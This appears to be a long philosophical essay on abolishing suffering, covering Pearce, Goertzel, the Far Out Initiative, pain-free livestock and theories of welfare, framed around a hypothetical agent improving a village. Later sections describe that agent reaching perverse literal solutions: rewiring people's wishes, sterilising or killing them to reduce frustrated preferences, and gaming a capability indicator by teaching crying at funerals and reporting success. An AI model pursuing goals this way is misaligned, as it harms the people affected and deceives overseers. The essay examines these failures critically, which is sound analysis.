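Someone who felt equally wonderful whatever happened would have no reason to take her hand off a hot kiln. Pearce therefore proposes "gradients of well-being", in which every experience feels good but some feel better than others.

Suppose experiences run from −10 for agony to +10 for bliss, and a burn takes a villager from +6 to −8. If every experience moved up by 11 points, the range would run from +1 to +21, and the same burn would take her from +17 to +3. She would never feel bad, but she would still drop 14 points. Pearce thinks this drop could serve the function that pain serves now.

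In an essay on his website, Reducing Suffering, Brian Tomasik doubts that removing the capacity for pain is so simple. He quotes the computer scientist Len Schubert, who imagines trying to build a robot that learns only from pleasure. If the robot enjoys looking after an injured leg, it will try to get injured. If it enjoys narrowly avoiding injury, it will look for danger. If it feels happier the safer it is, it may neglect an accidental injury.

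A designer could solve the first of these problems fairly easily by making the robot feel best when uninjured (+17, say), less good when injured and resting the leg (+10), and least good when injured and walking on it (+3). The robot would then have no reason to injure itself and a good reason to rest. But Schubert has a deeper worry. If moving the scale doesn't change the robot's behavior, an injured robot will still yell for help and struggle to get away, and it is hard to believe that it no longer suffers just because its designer replaced −8 with +3.

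Simple arithmetic supports him. Suppose a learning agent lives for a fixed number of steps, T, and tries to maximize its total reward. Adding a constant c to the reward at every step adds cT to the total for every course of action, so the agent's ranking of them stays the same. It will behave identically whether its rewards run from −10 to +10 or from +1 to +21. This result depends on the fixed lifespan, though. An agent that can end its own life early does best to stop at once if every step brings −1, and to carry on if every step brings +1. So one possible difference between a small pleasure and a pain is whether the being wants its experience to continue at all.

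Pearce can also answer that his proposal would change brain states rather than relabel them. Some people are cheerful by temperament and others gloomy, and both kinds hold down jobs and look after their children. Tomasik accepts this, and compares it to two teachers who get the same exam results, one by entertaining students and the other by threatening to fail them. He thinks large reductions in suffering are possible in principle, but that a functioning civilisation could probably never eliminate it, because some of its systems would always have to respond to bad news much as an animal in pain does.

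Removing the capacity for pain may also slow learning. Tomasik cites early experiments in which rats learned faster from punishment alone than from reward alone, and more recent work in which bees learned faster when they were punished for wrong choices as well as rewarded for right ones. But one study of people sorting objects into four categories found no difference between positive and negative feedback. None of these experiments tested Pearce's idea directly, since an animal that receives only rewards can still be hungry, bored or frightened. They do suggest that replacing pain with pleasure can sometimes slow learning, which is serious when the learner needs to avoid a danger such as fire.

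### Goertzel's switch

In *The Technological Elimination of Pain is Both Feasible and Possible* (2012), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel is less ambitious about happiness and more specific about the engineering. He uses pain asymbolia as his model. He divides pain processing into four levels: the sensors in the skin, the brain's representation of what they detect, an unconscious sense that the body is damaged or in danger, and a conscious understanding of the damage. He suggests that in asymbolia the information doesn't reach the unconscious sense of danger, while the other levels work more or less normally. People with the condition would then know that something had injured them, but it wouldn't hurt.

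If so, a brain implant might produce the same effect on command. Its user could notice a mosquito bite, move away from the swarm and then switch off the itching. Goertzel also suggests neurofeedback, in which people watch their own brain activity on a screen and learn by trial and error to turn down whatever makes pain hurt. He doesn't expect pleasure to fade along with pain, because what he has read about people with asymbolia suggests they can still enjoy things.

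Goertzel thinks it would be dangerous to give asymbolia to a young child, a dog or a bird, since they couldn't work out what the signals meant and would probably soon die. He says adults know enough to stop bending over when they get a warning signal from their back. But Berthier's patients with asymbolia were adults and still didn't protect themselves. Either their strokes damaged something besides the unconscious sense of danger, or people need that sense to act on what they understand. Goertzel's implant would be safe only in the first case, and he offers no way to tell which explanation is right. The implant's great advantage is that a person who found herself ignoring a broken ankle could switch it off and feel pain again, which nobody with a faulty Nav1.7 channel can do.

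### The Far Out Initiative

In 2023 Joshua Michael Sparks, in conversation with Pearce, founded the Far Out Initiative, a company meant to put some of these ideas into practice. Scott Alexander's 2024 profile on his blog Astral Codex Ten brought it most of its public attention. At the time the company hoped to reproduce the traits of Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman who feels almost no pain or anxiety. It planned to silence the genes FAAH and FAAH-OUT in human volunteers at a clinic on a Caribbean island. It also planned to breed gene-edited farm animals with the same resistance to suffering, which it called Ananda lines.

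It has since abandoned that programme. The Far Out Initiative (2026), in *An Update*, dated 3 May, gives four reasons:

- **The drugs failed.** The company points to the arthritis trial in which blocking FAAH did not relieve pain.
- **Cameron has had her mutations since conception.** They affected every stage of her brain's development, and changing an adult's blood chemistry can't reproduce that.
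- **Other carriers may be ordinary.** Someone searched UK Biobank, a large British store of genetic and health data, and found several people who seemed to have the same mutations but no unusual resistance to pain.
- **The delivery method was unsuitable.** The company had already conceded in 2024 that its chosen gene therapy might not get the changes where they were needed.

The company adds that its old plan, if it had worked as intended, would have sedated people rather than made them flourish. The account is unusually frank, but the search of UK Biobank was informal and someone should repeat it properly. The point about development is also a much stronger objection to the plan for adults than to the plan for livestock, because an animal edited as an embryo would grow up with the change, as Cameron did.

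The new plan is to use focused ultrasound, which can alter the activity of a small area deep in the brain. A surgeon would first replace a piece of the patient's skull with material that lets ultrasound through. *Valence Engineering*, the Far Out Initiative's current funding appeal, names four targets, including a circuit involved in lasting anxiety and another that makes pain feel like an emergency. The first patients would be people with severe chronic pain, anxiety or depression that other treatments haven't helped. The company wants to reduce persistent distress that serves no purpose and leave the response to real threats intact. This aim is closer to treating chronic pain than to Pearce's pain-free biosphere.

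As of May 2026 the company listed four people on its core team and was seeking $100,000 to keep going for about a year. The money would pay for its founder's work, recruitment, legal costs and further documents while it looked for the millions it needs to build prototypes. So the best-known organisation devoted to abolishing suffering has a research plan but no treatment. The effects of ultrasound should wear off, so the researchers can test each circuit reversibly. The company promises to drop any target that doesn't reduce distress as predicted and to publish the failure.

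### Telling replacement from removal

If a person's pain were replaced in Pearce's sense, she would notice a sprained ankle, unlike someone without Nav1.7, and would want to protect it, unlike the patients with asymbolia. She would feel noticeably less good, but never bad, and that change would lead her to rest the ankle. She would feel better as it healed.

Cameron is weak evidence that such people exist, because her unnoticed burns and worn-out hip suggest that she has lost most of the signal for bodily injury. She is better evidence about mood, since she apparently stays cheerful and still cares about other people.

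To show that replacement works, researchers would need to switch a treatment on and off in the same people, without telling them which was which, and ask how they felt each time. With the treatment on, the volunteers should report less distress but still notice that some things were worse than others, and still learn to avoid a harmful stimulus. The researchers would then have to follow them for years, because the joint damage in Xie and colleagues' patient built up over decades. Nobody has done any of this. For the reasons given earlier about altered brains, researchers could not rely on a scan alone to confirm that someone's worst moments had become mildly pleasant.

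If it worked in the village and the villagers kept all their present happiness, they would have 120,000 units of happiness and no suffering. Ordinary utilitarians and every kind of negative utilitarian would prefer this to the cure, which leaves 2,000 units of suffering. But an agent that only minimises suffering would have no reason to make the extra effort, because removing all unpleasant feeling already brings total suffering to zero, whether or not the villagers can still notice when they are being burned.

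### The blind hens

Philosophers have debated this choice in most detail about farm animals. Hens in crowded cages peck at each other's feathers, sometimes causing wounds or death, so farmers often trim their beaks. In 1985, Ali and Cheng reported on hens with inherited blindness. *The Blind Hens' Challenge* (Sandøe, Hocking and colleagues, 2014) summarises the findings, which were that blindness seemed to reduce this harmful behaviour without causing suffering or preventing pleasure. Blind hens might therefore be better off in such cages than hens that can see.

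In 2008 the philosopher Paul Thompson used the blind hens to pose a puzzle about disenhancement, which means altering an animal to lack some capacity so that its welfare improves in given conditions. Most people recoil from breeding blind hens for cages, yet the leading theories of how to treat animals seem to allow it. A utilitarian should welcome a hen that suffers less. A defender of animal rights will object to the cage, but will object equally whether or not the hen can see. And an animal altered to have no experiences at all would fall outside both theories, since it could not suffer or have rights.

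Thompson looked for a good argument to support people's revulsion and didn't find one. Some critics say that blinding hens violates the integrity of the species, but a species has no welfare of its own, and the individual hen may be better off. Others appeal to disgust, but people have been disgusted by many harmless things. Thompson tentatively suggested that the fault might lie in the people carrying out such a project, who would be showing arrogance and coldness. The philosopher Clare Palmer replied that someone could breed disenhanced animals with humility and compassion, because they couldn't change the farms and wanted to reduce the suffering there.

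The puzzle depends partly on facts about hens that have since become less clear. *Behavioural consequences of visual deprivation occurring at hatch* (Hocking, Haldane and colleagues, 2015) compared sighted chickens with two lines that were blind from hatching or went blind later. Chicks of both these lines had trouble finding or eating food in their first week. As adults, unlike the sighted birds, they walked in circles, pecked at the air and held their heads up as if looking at the stars. They also pecked less at their surroundings and were less likely to do things together. The sighted birds were White Leghorns, so some of the differences may come from other genes. Still, strange repetitive behaviour is often a sign of poor welfare, and a hen that pecks its neighbours less isn't necessarily doing well. Sandøe and colleagues accordingly deny that people who care only about welfare must endorse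 blind hens. They think theories that appeal to an animal's rights or nature deal with disenhancement no better.

### Livestock that don't mind pain

*Knocking Out Pain in Livestock* (Shriver, 2009) proposes removing the unpleasantness of pain, which is a more direct way to improve a caged animal's welfare than removing its sight. Adam Shriver would rather people gave up factory-farmed meat altogether, but he doesn't expect moral argument alone to reverse the rise in meat consumption. He notes that Americans ate 222 pounds of meat per person in 2007, up from 190 in 1975, the year Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* made the case against factory farming.

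His proposal relies on two experiments with knock-out mice, which lack a particular gene. In the first, Feng Wei and colleagues removed two enzymes, AC1 and AC8, which help strengthen connections between neurons in the anterior cingulate cortex after an injury. The mice reacted normally to a hot plate, to heat on the tail and to pressure. But when the researchers injected a paw with formalin, an irritant that hurts for hours, the mice licked the paw much less than ordinary mice. An injection into the anterior cingulate that made up for the missing enzymes restored the licking, which suggests that this region was responsible for the difference.

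But licking may be partly a reflex, so it doesn't reliably show how much an animal minds. The second experiment used a better test, whether mice learn to avoid a place where they have had a formalin injection. Zhou-Feng Chen's team looked for genes that are active in the anterior cingulate but not in most of the rest of the brain, and picked one that makes a small protein called P311. Mice without P311 were as sensitive to heat and pressure as ordinary mice, but unlike them, they didn't learn to avoid the place.

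Shriver takes this to mean that the mice felt the injection but didn't mind it. That is a reasonable reading, but a mouse with a poor memory for places would behave the same way, so it needs support from memory tests. Shriver admits that nobody had shown the same change would work in a pig or a cow, but says that if these genes turn out to be the wrong ones, researchers will probably soon find others.

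His argument for using such animals has seven premises, several of them about what consumers would accept. Its core is shorter:

1. Factory farming will continue, because too few people will become vegetarian to end it.
2. Animals that lacked the unpleasantness of pain would suffer less on these farms than today's animals do.
3. Less suffering is better than more.
4. So farmers should replace today's animals with the altered ones.

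### Will the farming continue anyway?

Many people who oppose factory farming think the proposal would help it survive. Shoppers might stop feeling guilty about meat, and legislators might lose interest in reform. Shriver counts the money companies could make from "pain-free" meat as an advantage. That money would give them a reason to support the change, but also to defend the farms afterwards.

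How much this matters depends on how much longer the farming would last. If the alteration removed 60 per cent of the animals' suffering, each year of farming would cause 40 per cent as much as before. Total suffering would be higher only if the alteration made the farming last more than two and a half times as long. If factory farming would otherwise have ended in ten years, it would have to continue for more than 25. That is possible, but opponents need to show more than that reform would be slower. The calculation also assumes that the number of animals stays the same, but people might buy more meat if they felt less guilty about eating it.

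In *Genetically modifying livestock for improved welfare*, Shriver and McConnachie (2018) prefer altered animals to the status quo. But they say the strongest argument against pursuing the idea is that there may be better alternatives, such as a dramatic shift towards farming plants. Shriver had already said in 2009 that he would prefer meat grown from cells, because then nobody would have to wonder whether an animal had suffered. If such alternatives are realistic, altered animals and the status quo are not the only options.

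### Would the altered animals suffer less?

An animal that doesn't mind pain will injure itself more often and may not show its injuries. Shriver expects such animals to keep their reflexes, but he accepts that they might be slower to learn what to avoid, and that farmers might have to protect them at some expense. He thinks this would matter less for sows and veal calves that can barely move in their pens. But those animals can develop severe joint damage, which a farmer might miss if they don't limp. An untreated infection can make an animal weak, feverish and frightened even if the infected part doesn't hurt.

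People might also treat the animals worse. After Shriver made his case in the *New York Times* in 2010, one reply in *Letters on Shriver* (2010) predicted that "barbaric treatment" would become acceptable on farms. In *knock out meat continued* (2009), the philosopher Jean Kazez argues that workers who believe animals feel less pain will be rougher with them, even if someone has carefully explained that the animals still feel some pain. Shriver had raised this danger himself, because a pig that doesn't mind bruises may still be terrified of the person causing them, but Kazez thinks he should have worried about it more.

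Removing an animal's pain would not remove all its unpleasant feelings. An animal with 6 units of pain and 4 of other distress a year would be better off without the pain only if its other distress stayed below 10. Rougher handling would therefore have to more than double that distress to cancel the gain. Shriver hopes the alteration might also reduce some other distress, since the anterior cingulate seems to be involved in anxiety and depression as well as pain.

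### Is less suffering always better?

Nearly everyone accepts that less suffering is better if nothing else changes, but removing the capacity for pain may well change other things. Shriver mentions that mother mammals without a working anterior cingulate stop responding to the cries of their young. He presents this as promising for dairy cows, because it might spare them the distress they show when farmers take their calves away. But a cow that doesn't mind losing her calf may also get nothing out of having one. That would be a real loss on farms where calves stay with their mothers, and a much smaller one where farmers remove the calf within a day or so.

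Critics who think an animal has a good of its own often cite Bernard Rollin, who held that each kind of animal has a nature, or telos. A pig's nature includes rooting in the earth and living with other pigs, and Rollin thought that keeping pigs in ways that frustrate this nature wrongs them. But he didn't think changing an animal's nature was wrong in itself. He proposed the principle of conservation of welfare, which Shriver adopts, that altered animals should be no worse off than their parent stock would have been without the change, and ideally better off. Rollin would have preferred to change the farm, but if the farm stays as it is, his principle permits altering pigs so that they are content there.

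Anyone who objects on the basis of an animal's nature must explain why that nature matters apart from the welfare of the animals that have it. One answer is that a pig's life contains good things besides pleasant feelings, such as exploring and forming bonds, and that a pig without them lacks something even if it is content. This is a serious position, but it counts at least as strongly against keeping pigs in crates as against editing their genes. A crated pig that had lost only the unpleasantness of pain would still be as eager to explore and would still be unable to do so.

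### Taking part in the farming

Even if all three premises are true, someone can refuse to help on the grounds that a better outcome isn't always one they ought to bring about. A doctor might refuse to give prisoners painkillers if their captors wanted the drugs only so that the beatings could continue. The prisoners would suffer less with the drugs, but the doctor would be working for the people who beat them. In the same way, a scientist who designs an animal to fit a cage takes part in caging it.

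Shriver answers defenders of animal rights that if farming continues, the only choice is between violating the animals' rights and making them suffer, or just violating their rights. That is persuasive advice for a legislator who can't end factory farming, but less so for the doctor, who also has to decide what sort of enterprise to join. Yet if the doctor refuses, the prisoners are worse off.

Katrien Devolder and Matthias Eggel's 2019 paper *No Pain, No Gain?* makes a similar case for disenhancing most laboratory animals. Some objections to altering livestock are weaker for laboratory animals. People can live well without factory-farmed meat, but if some medical research can't be done without animals, the researcher has no equally good alternative. Laboratories already have a duty to reduce the pain their procedures cause, and their staff can inspect each animal far more closely than a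 farmer with thousands of birds can. Scientists studying pain would still need animals that feel it, and missing pain pathways might distort the results of other experiments. In a survey, vegetarians and members of animal-protection groups firmly opposed pain-free laboratory animals.

### Harming an animal that would not otherwise exist

The simplest objection to all these proposals is that they harm the animals. In her 2011 reply to Thompson, Palmer argued that this is surprisingly hard to defend when the alteration takes place before a particular animal exists, for example through breeding. A hen bred to be blind never had sight to lose. If the farmer had bred a sighted hen instead, it would have been a different bird, from a different egg and sperm. So the blind hen isn't worse off than she would otherwise have been, because she wouldn't have existed.

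Philosophers call this the non-identity problem and usually discuss it with human examples. A woman has a temporary illness that would probably leave a child she conceived now with a serious disability. If she waits three months, she can expect a healthy child. She doesn't wait, and her child has a disability but a life worth living. Most people think she should have waited. Yet she didn't make her child worse off, because if she had waited, she would have had a different child.

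Palmer's argument also undermines a claim made in favor of disenhancement. Thompson had said that blind hens are better off than they otherwise might be, but if a blind hen isn't worse off than a sighted one would have been in her place, she isn't better off either. Shriver's argument avoids this problem because it compares the total suffering in two possible worlds and doesn't depend on any animal benefiting. But Palmer warns that people who accept this impersonal way of counting may have to accept other conclusions, such as a duty to intervene in the lives of wild animals, or to keep breeding animals as long as each one adds a little happiness.

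The timing of the change now matters a great deal, which is odd. If a farmer fed hens a chemical that blinded the embryos already growing in their eggs, he could harm or benefit those chicks, because they would have existed anyway. If he bred from blind parents, he could do neither. Few people would think one of these much worse than the other. This suggests that a life may be bad for someone without being worse than an alternative. The Bedouin sisters' inability to feel pain was bad for them, and it would have been just as bad if they could never have been born without it. Palmer notes that this idea of harm has its own difficulties, but it explains why a painless animal could be harmed even if it couldn't have existed in any other form.

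### Changing the villagers and changing their children

The villagers, unlike the hens, already exist. If the agent takes away the potter's pain, her life can be clearly compared with the one she would otherwise have had, and she can be worse off. She has plans that depend on being able to use her hands. She may also want to keep her capacity to grieve for her parents, and the agent could ask her whether she does.

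A child who has never felt pain loses nothing in this sense, and nobody could have asked her before she was conceived. An agent forbidden to alter existing villagers could therefore still alter everyone born from now on. It would never make anyone worse off than they would have been otherwise, and within a lifetime nobody in the village would be able to suffer. If that is wrong, it must be because of something about the new villagers' lives or the world they live in, not because the agent took something from them.

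The Far Out Initiative now thinks that Cameron's traits depend on how her brain developed. If so, a treatment might work on embryos, which cannot consent, but not on adults who want it. The safest subjects for an experiment are adults who understand it and can withdraw, but a treatment that works in them may differ greatly from one that works from conception.

Conscious machines, if anyone builds them, could also be designed without the capacity for pain. Agarwal and Edelman (2020), in *Functionally Effective Conscious AI Without Suffering*, reject the simplest design, a machine with no negative experiences, because they think it wouldn't prefer success to failure and so couldn't function well. They propose two other approaches. One is to train the machine to identify with bare awareness instead of the self that has goals and setbacks, as some experienced meditators describe doing. Bad experiences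 would still occur, but the machine wouldn't take them to be happening to it. The other is to change what the machine counts as itself. In a common design, one part of a learning system acts and another evaluates the results, and a machine that identified with both might find the evaluations easier to escape. The machine could also run without a self during routine work and switch one on only for difficult decisions. Agarwal and Edelman leave open whether either approach would prevent suffering without making the machine less capable. Success would also be hard to verify, because a machine could learn to say that its bad experiences belong to nobody and still suffer.

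## Counting pleasure, preferences or capabilities instead

A designer who sees the problem with minimising suffering might give the agent a fuller idea of welfare to pursue. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) sort the main theories of welfare into three groups. Hedonists judge a life by its balance of pleasure and pain. Desire theorists judge it by how far the person gets what she wants. Objective-list theorists judge it by whether it contains certain goods, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, which they think benefit her whether or not she wants them.

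### Pleasure

Hedonists, like anyone who simply adds up happiness and suffering, object to removing the capacity for pain only because people would lose happiness with it. An agent with this view would have no reason to leave the capacity in place if it could replace the lost happiness.

Muehlhauser and Helm describe how a machine might maximise pleasure. They cite neuroscientists who think that no sensation is pleasant in itself, and that small brain regions called hedonic hotspots add a "pleasure gloss" to some sensations. The machine could apply the strongest possible gloss to everything the villagers feel, so that the potter would enjoy a burn as much as a meal. Or it could restructure their brains so that one experience, such as lying motionless on the ground, gets all the gloss. If that gave each villager 100 units of happiness a year and no suffering, the village would reach 400,000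 over the 40 years, more than three times what the cure achieves.

Robert Nozick introduced the best-known argument against hedonism in 1974. In his 1989 version, a machine can give people any experience they like. Someone connected to it feels as if she is writing a great poem or loving a person who loves her back, and she doesn't remember connecting. Nobody outside needs her, because everyone else can connect too. Nozick asks whether a person should connect for life. If only experience matters, it seems they should, so people who refuse apparently value something else, such as really writing the poem.

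The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports that 84 per cent of the people Dan Weijers surveyed turned down the 1974 version of the thought experiment. But about a third of those who refused did not accept the terms of the story (they might worry, for example, that the machine would break down). People may also prefer to stay where they are. When Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine that they were already connected and would wake up in prison if they left, only 13 per cent chose to leave. The prospect of prison makes this weaker evidence of a preference for staying, but students who heard only that their real lives were very different still split about evenly. Weijers then asked people to choose for a stranger who had already spent half his life in the machine, and 55 per cent chose the machine.

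In another of these experiments, which matters more for the village, Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven replaced the machine with a pill that changes how people feel but leaves them in contact with the world. The proportion who accepted rose from 29 to 53 per cent. The agent's operation is much more like the pill than the machine. If the potter's father dies after the agent has removed all her unpleasant feelings, she knows that he is dead and attends a real funeral, but she feels cheerful there. An objector has to say that her feelings don't fit the situation, which is a different objection from Nozick's. A person could therefore reject hedonism because of the experience machine and still have no objection to the operation.

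A post on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics calls the objection a distraction, partly because it is hard to see why being in the real world matters. The post argues that the useful question is what besides pleasure might make a life better.

### Satisfied preferences

For a desire theorist, removing the capacity for pain is wrong only where somebody objects. If the potter wants to be able to mourn her father, the agent harms her by taking that ability away, however pleasant her life is afterwards, but it does not harm a neighbour who has always wanted to be rid of his pain.

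In most versions of desire theory, what a person wants must really happen, so seeming to write a poem does not satisfy a wish to write one. Philosophers have usually concluded that the experience machine is no problem for desire theories, but Bramble (2016) questions this in *The Experience Machine*. One difficulty, explained in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that a minority of people want to connect to the machine, and a desire theorist has to say that their lives would be better inside it.

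The literal solution is to rewire people to want only to lie on the ground, which requires no deception. Muehlhauser and Helm give two reasons why this would be easier for a machine than building a utopia. First, people's preferences are often inconsistent. A villager who would rather live by the river than on the hill, on the hill than in the woods, and in the woods than by the river will always want to be somewhere else. Second, people's preferences conflict, as when two families want the same field. Even an extremely powerful agent can't give both families the whole field, but it can make one of them stop wanting it.

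The philosopher David Chalmers, whom Muehlhauser and Helm quote, warned in 2010 against a machine that ensures "our values are fulfilled by changing our values". The danger arises when a machine's goal is to fulfil human wishes, whatever they are. A designer could instead give it the goal of bringing about the particular things people now wish for, such as peace. Rewiring people to be indifferent to peace would not achieve that goal. But the goal would be based on what the villagers wished for on one day, and people change their minds over 40 years.

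Derek Parfit gave a simpler example of the problem with adding up satisfied desires. He imagined an addictive drug that gives no pleasure and does no harm. An addict wakes every morning with a very strong desire for an injection, and always has one available. The addict satisfies another strong desire every day, but this doesn't make his life better.

Chris Heathwood responds to cases like this by counting only desires for things that genuinely attract a person, and ignoring mere urges to act. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that an attraction may not be genuine if something, such as a drug, has hijacked the normal process that produces desires. This would exclude the addict's craving, and probably a wish that an agent implanted overnight. It is less clear whether it would exclude a wish that an agent instilled slowly, through advertising and praise, because people acquire many of their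 ordinary tastes that way.

### Frustrated preferences only

Parfit's drug is no puzzle for anyone who accepts antifrustrationism, which Christoph Fehige defends in *A Pareto Principle for Possible People* (1998). He holds that, other things being equal, having a satisfied preference is exactly as good as not having the preference, while having a frustrated one is worse. *Minimalist views of wellbeing* (Ajantaival, 2023) quotes a similar idea from Peter Singer, who compared creating an unsatisfied preference to entering a debit in a ledger, which satisfying the preference cancels. On Fehige's view, the addict gains nothing from his injections, and the agent gains nothing by giving the villagers new wishes that are easy to satisfy.

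Antifrustrationism also counts painless killing as a harm, unlike a theory that minimises suffering. Ajantaival explains that, on this view, things a person never experiences can affect her welfare, so an early death can leave her worse off. The anonymous *Negative Utilitarianism FAQ*, which defends a closely related view, says that death violates a wish to go on living rather than simply removing it. It concludes that human extinction would be a great evil unless nobody objected to it.

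But nobody can frustrate the preferences of people who never exist. Suppose that each of the 100 villagers has 100 equally important preferences. One will be frustrated whatever the agent does, and another is to have descendants. Every later generation would also have 100 people, each with 100 preferences, one of which would be frustrated. The table gives the total number of frustrated preferences for different numbers of later generations the agent considers.

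| Later generations | Leaving people alone | Preventing all births | Killing everyone |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 200 | 200 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 1,100 | 200 | 10,000 |
| 200 | 20,100 | 200 | 10,000 |

If the agent looks at least two generations ahead, its best option is to sterilise the villagers, who then live out their lives with everything else they wanted. If it looks 100 generations ahead, even killing them scores better than leaving them alone, though still far worse than sterilising them.

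The *Negative Utilitarianism FAQ* accepts that its view could favour extinction in theory, but replies that this depends on the facts, since future people might have almost no frustrated preferences. It also accepts that creating someone with 99 per cent of her preferences satisfied is slightly worse than not creating her. To make this seem less strange, it asks whether people would accept a 1 per cent chance of creating a horrible world for a 99 per cent chance of creating a paradise. Many would refuse. But the comparison isn't very convincing, because a person with a nearly perfect life can decide that the bad parts were worth it, while the people in the horrible world get nothing in return.

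An agent can also reduce frustration among living people by erasing the preferences it can't satisfy. Suppose it removes both the potter's ability to grieve and her wish to keep that ability. If death violates a wish to live, this presumably violates her wish too, since in neither case did she change her mind. But people also lose wishes without being harmed. A contented nurse who wanted to drive trains when she was six isn't harmed by having lost that wish. A preference theorist therefore needs a way to distinguish a change of mind from a violation.

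### Adaptive preferences

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster discussed the fable of a fox that can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. He called preferences like the fox's adaptive, because they shift to fit what is available without the person noticing. He contrasted them with deliberate changes, such as when someone trains herself to want less because she thinks she will live better that way.

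Amartya Sen argued that adaptation makes both happiness and desire poor measures of how people are doing. He cited a survey taken near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. In it, 48.5 per cent of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with only 2.5 per cent of widows, although Indian widows were an especially deprived group. Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), described malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh whose village had no reliable clean water. They apparently felt no anger about these conditions until a government programme encouraged them to think they deserved better.

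Outsiders can easily abuse this idea to dismiss anything poor people say. Uma Narayan argues that women in such positions often understand their situation well and are making the best of bad options. The widows in Sen's example may also have had reasons not to complain to a stranger conducting a survey.

### Endorsement after the fact

The hardest case for preference theories is a person who sincerely approves of something done to her without her consent. Suppose the agent removes all the potter's unpleasant feelings while she is asleep. A year later her father dies. She remembers that she used to dread his death, notices that she isn't sad, and says she is glad about the change.

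Elster's account doesn't quite fit her, because she has not persuaded herself to settle for less, and her life may really feel better than it did. But the agent has altered the faculties she would need to notice a loss. If she would approve of the operation whether it had been good or bad for her, her approval isn't evidence of either.

Sincere approval can mislead even when nobody has altered a person's brain. Muehlhauser and Helm describe an experiment in which men chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. The researchers sometimes used sleight of hand to give a man the photograph he had rejected, then asked why he had chosen it. Very few noticed, and the rest explained a choice they hadn't made, saying for example that they liked the woman's smile when they had picked a solemn face. And if people tend to favour whatever life they think they already have, as De Brigard's students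 may have done, the potter might approve of her new life for that reason alone.

So her later preference can't be enough to justify the operation. The *Negative Utilitarianism FAQ* gives the extreme example of an evil scientist who engineers beings that live in misery but have a very strong wish to go on living. If endorsement were enough, the scientist would have done nothing wrong.

Her earlier preference has the great advantage that the agent didn't produce it. But people often refuse things they are later glad to have had. In 1975 the psychiatrist Alan Stone proposed justifying some compulsory treatment by the gratitude patients could be expected to feel once they recovered. That seems right for some patients, such as a man whose depression has convinced him that nothing could help.

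People can be grateful for the result of a treatment and still object to having been given it. In 1973 a gas explosion in Texas left Dax Cowart blind and severely burned, and doctors treated him for many months while he begged them to stop. He later became a lawyer, married and said that he was happy, but he maintained that the doctors had been wrong to treat him against his will. Similarly, the potter can say that her life is going well without agreeing that the agent was entitled to change it.

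A third standard is what she would want if she were fully informed. Its appeal is clear from Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's example of someone who wants a slice of cherry pie because he doesn't know he is allergic to cherries. Eating it would satisfy his desire but do him no good. Muehlhauser and Helm recommend theories of this kind as the most promising basis for a machine's goals, because they correct mistakes and leave room for people's values to improve. They admit that nobody knows the right way to work out a person's informed values, or how far different people's informed values would agree.

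Another problem is that the potter might have to live without grief to know what such a life is like, and by then she would no longer be the person whose opinion was in question. Even with all the facts, she might hold one opinion before the operation and another after it. On the website Reducing Suffering, Brian Tomasik argues that there is no neutral way to weigh the preference of Bob, who is glad to exist, against that of Alice, who wishes she had never been born. There may also be no neutral way to weigh the potter's preference before the operation against her preference after it.

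When the potter's earlier and later preferences conflict, the earlier one is the best safeguard. Information might correct it, but in the village the agent would supply that information. A child whom the agent altered before birth has no earlier preference to rely on. Anyone who thinks the child has lost out needs a standard that doesn't depend on what she wants.

### Capabilities and objective lists

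Sen and Nussbaum proposed looking at people's capabilities, meaning what they are able to do and be. Sen's standard example compares a person who is fasting with one who is starving. They may eat equally little, but only the fasting person could eat more.

Nussbaum's list of ten central capabilities includes life, bodily health, play and emotions. Emotions include the ability to grieve, to love, and to feel longing, gratitude and justified anger. An agent that removes all unpleasant feeling therefore takes part of a central capability from the potter, even if she approves, and leaves the child without it too. The agent can't make up for this with extra happiness, because Nussbaum thinks people are entitled to a minimum of each capability and that plenty of one doesn't compensate for the lack of another.

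Her list treats bodily pain differently: it includes being able to avoid pain that serves no purpose, but not the capacity to feel pain. Removing useless chronic pain would therefore count as a gain, and removing all pain as a loss mainly because of the injuries that follow.

Nussbaum's theory leads to these verdicts because it counts what a person is able to feel and do, as well as what she actually feels and does. Two villagers might both happen never to suffer an injury or a bereavement, though the agent has removed the capacities for pain and grief from only one of them. If their lives feel the same throughout, a hedonist must rate them as equally good. A desire theorist can rate them differently only if one of the villagers cared about having those capacities. For Nussbaum, the altered villager lacks something even though she would never have used it.

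A power that is never used can still be valuable as insurance, since nobody knew beforehand that these two would be so lucky. A hedonist can agree with that. But some powers may also matter before they are used. Loving someone seems to involve being disposed to grieve if he dies, so removing that disposition may change the potter's relationship with her father while he is still alive. Many people would give up toothache more readily than grief, perhaps because toothache has no such connection with anything they value.

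A list has the disadvantage that whoever applies it must sometimes overrule people about their own lives. A widower who has grieved for twenty years might gladly have his capacity for grief removed. Nussbaum wants governments to secure capabilities and let adults decide whether to use them, as someone with plenty of food may choose to fast. But a person can end a fast, while the operation the widower wants is permanent. Forbidding it would make him go on suffering to preserve a capacity he hates. If the list permits it, however, the capacity is protected only as long as people wish to keep it, and the agent knows how to change their wishes. Objective lists can fail to meet Peter Railton's requirement, cited by Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, that whatever is good for a person must appeal to her to some degree, at least if she were rational and aware.

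These theories also have literal solutions. One version, perfectionism, holds that a creature's good lies in developing and exercising the capacities that make it the kind of creature it is. An agent able to change the villagers' nature could make it very easy to fulfil, much as it could give them wishes that are easy to satisfy. It might also replace the villagers. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that on perfectionist theories Voyager, an AI agent that steadily builds up skills in the video game Minecraft, or a system like it, could come to have significant wellbeing. An agent maximising the development of capacities might find that such programs need far fewer resources than people.

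Ajantaival describes lists that contain only bad things, such as ignorance, constraint and premature death. These lists have the same literal solution as antifrustrationism, because none of those things can happen to people who are never born.

Nussbaum's list of human capabilities is harder to satisfy by changing human nature, but the agent still has to measure the capabilities, and they are especially hard to observe. A villager who hasn't wept all year may be unable to grieve, or she may have lost nobody. To test her directly, the agent would have to make her believe that someone she loved had died. A humane designer would choose a gentler indicator, perhaps whether people mourn at funerals. But an agent that had removed everyone's grief could then teach them to cry at funerals and report that the capability was intact.

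### Does a being that cannot feel have any welfare?

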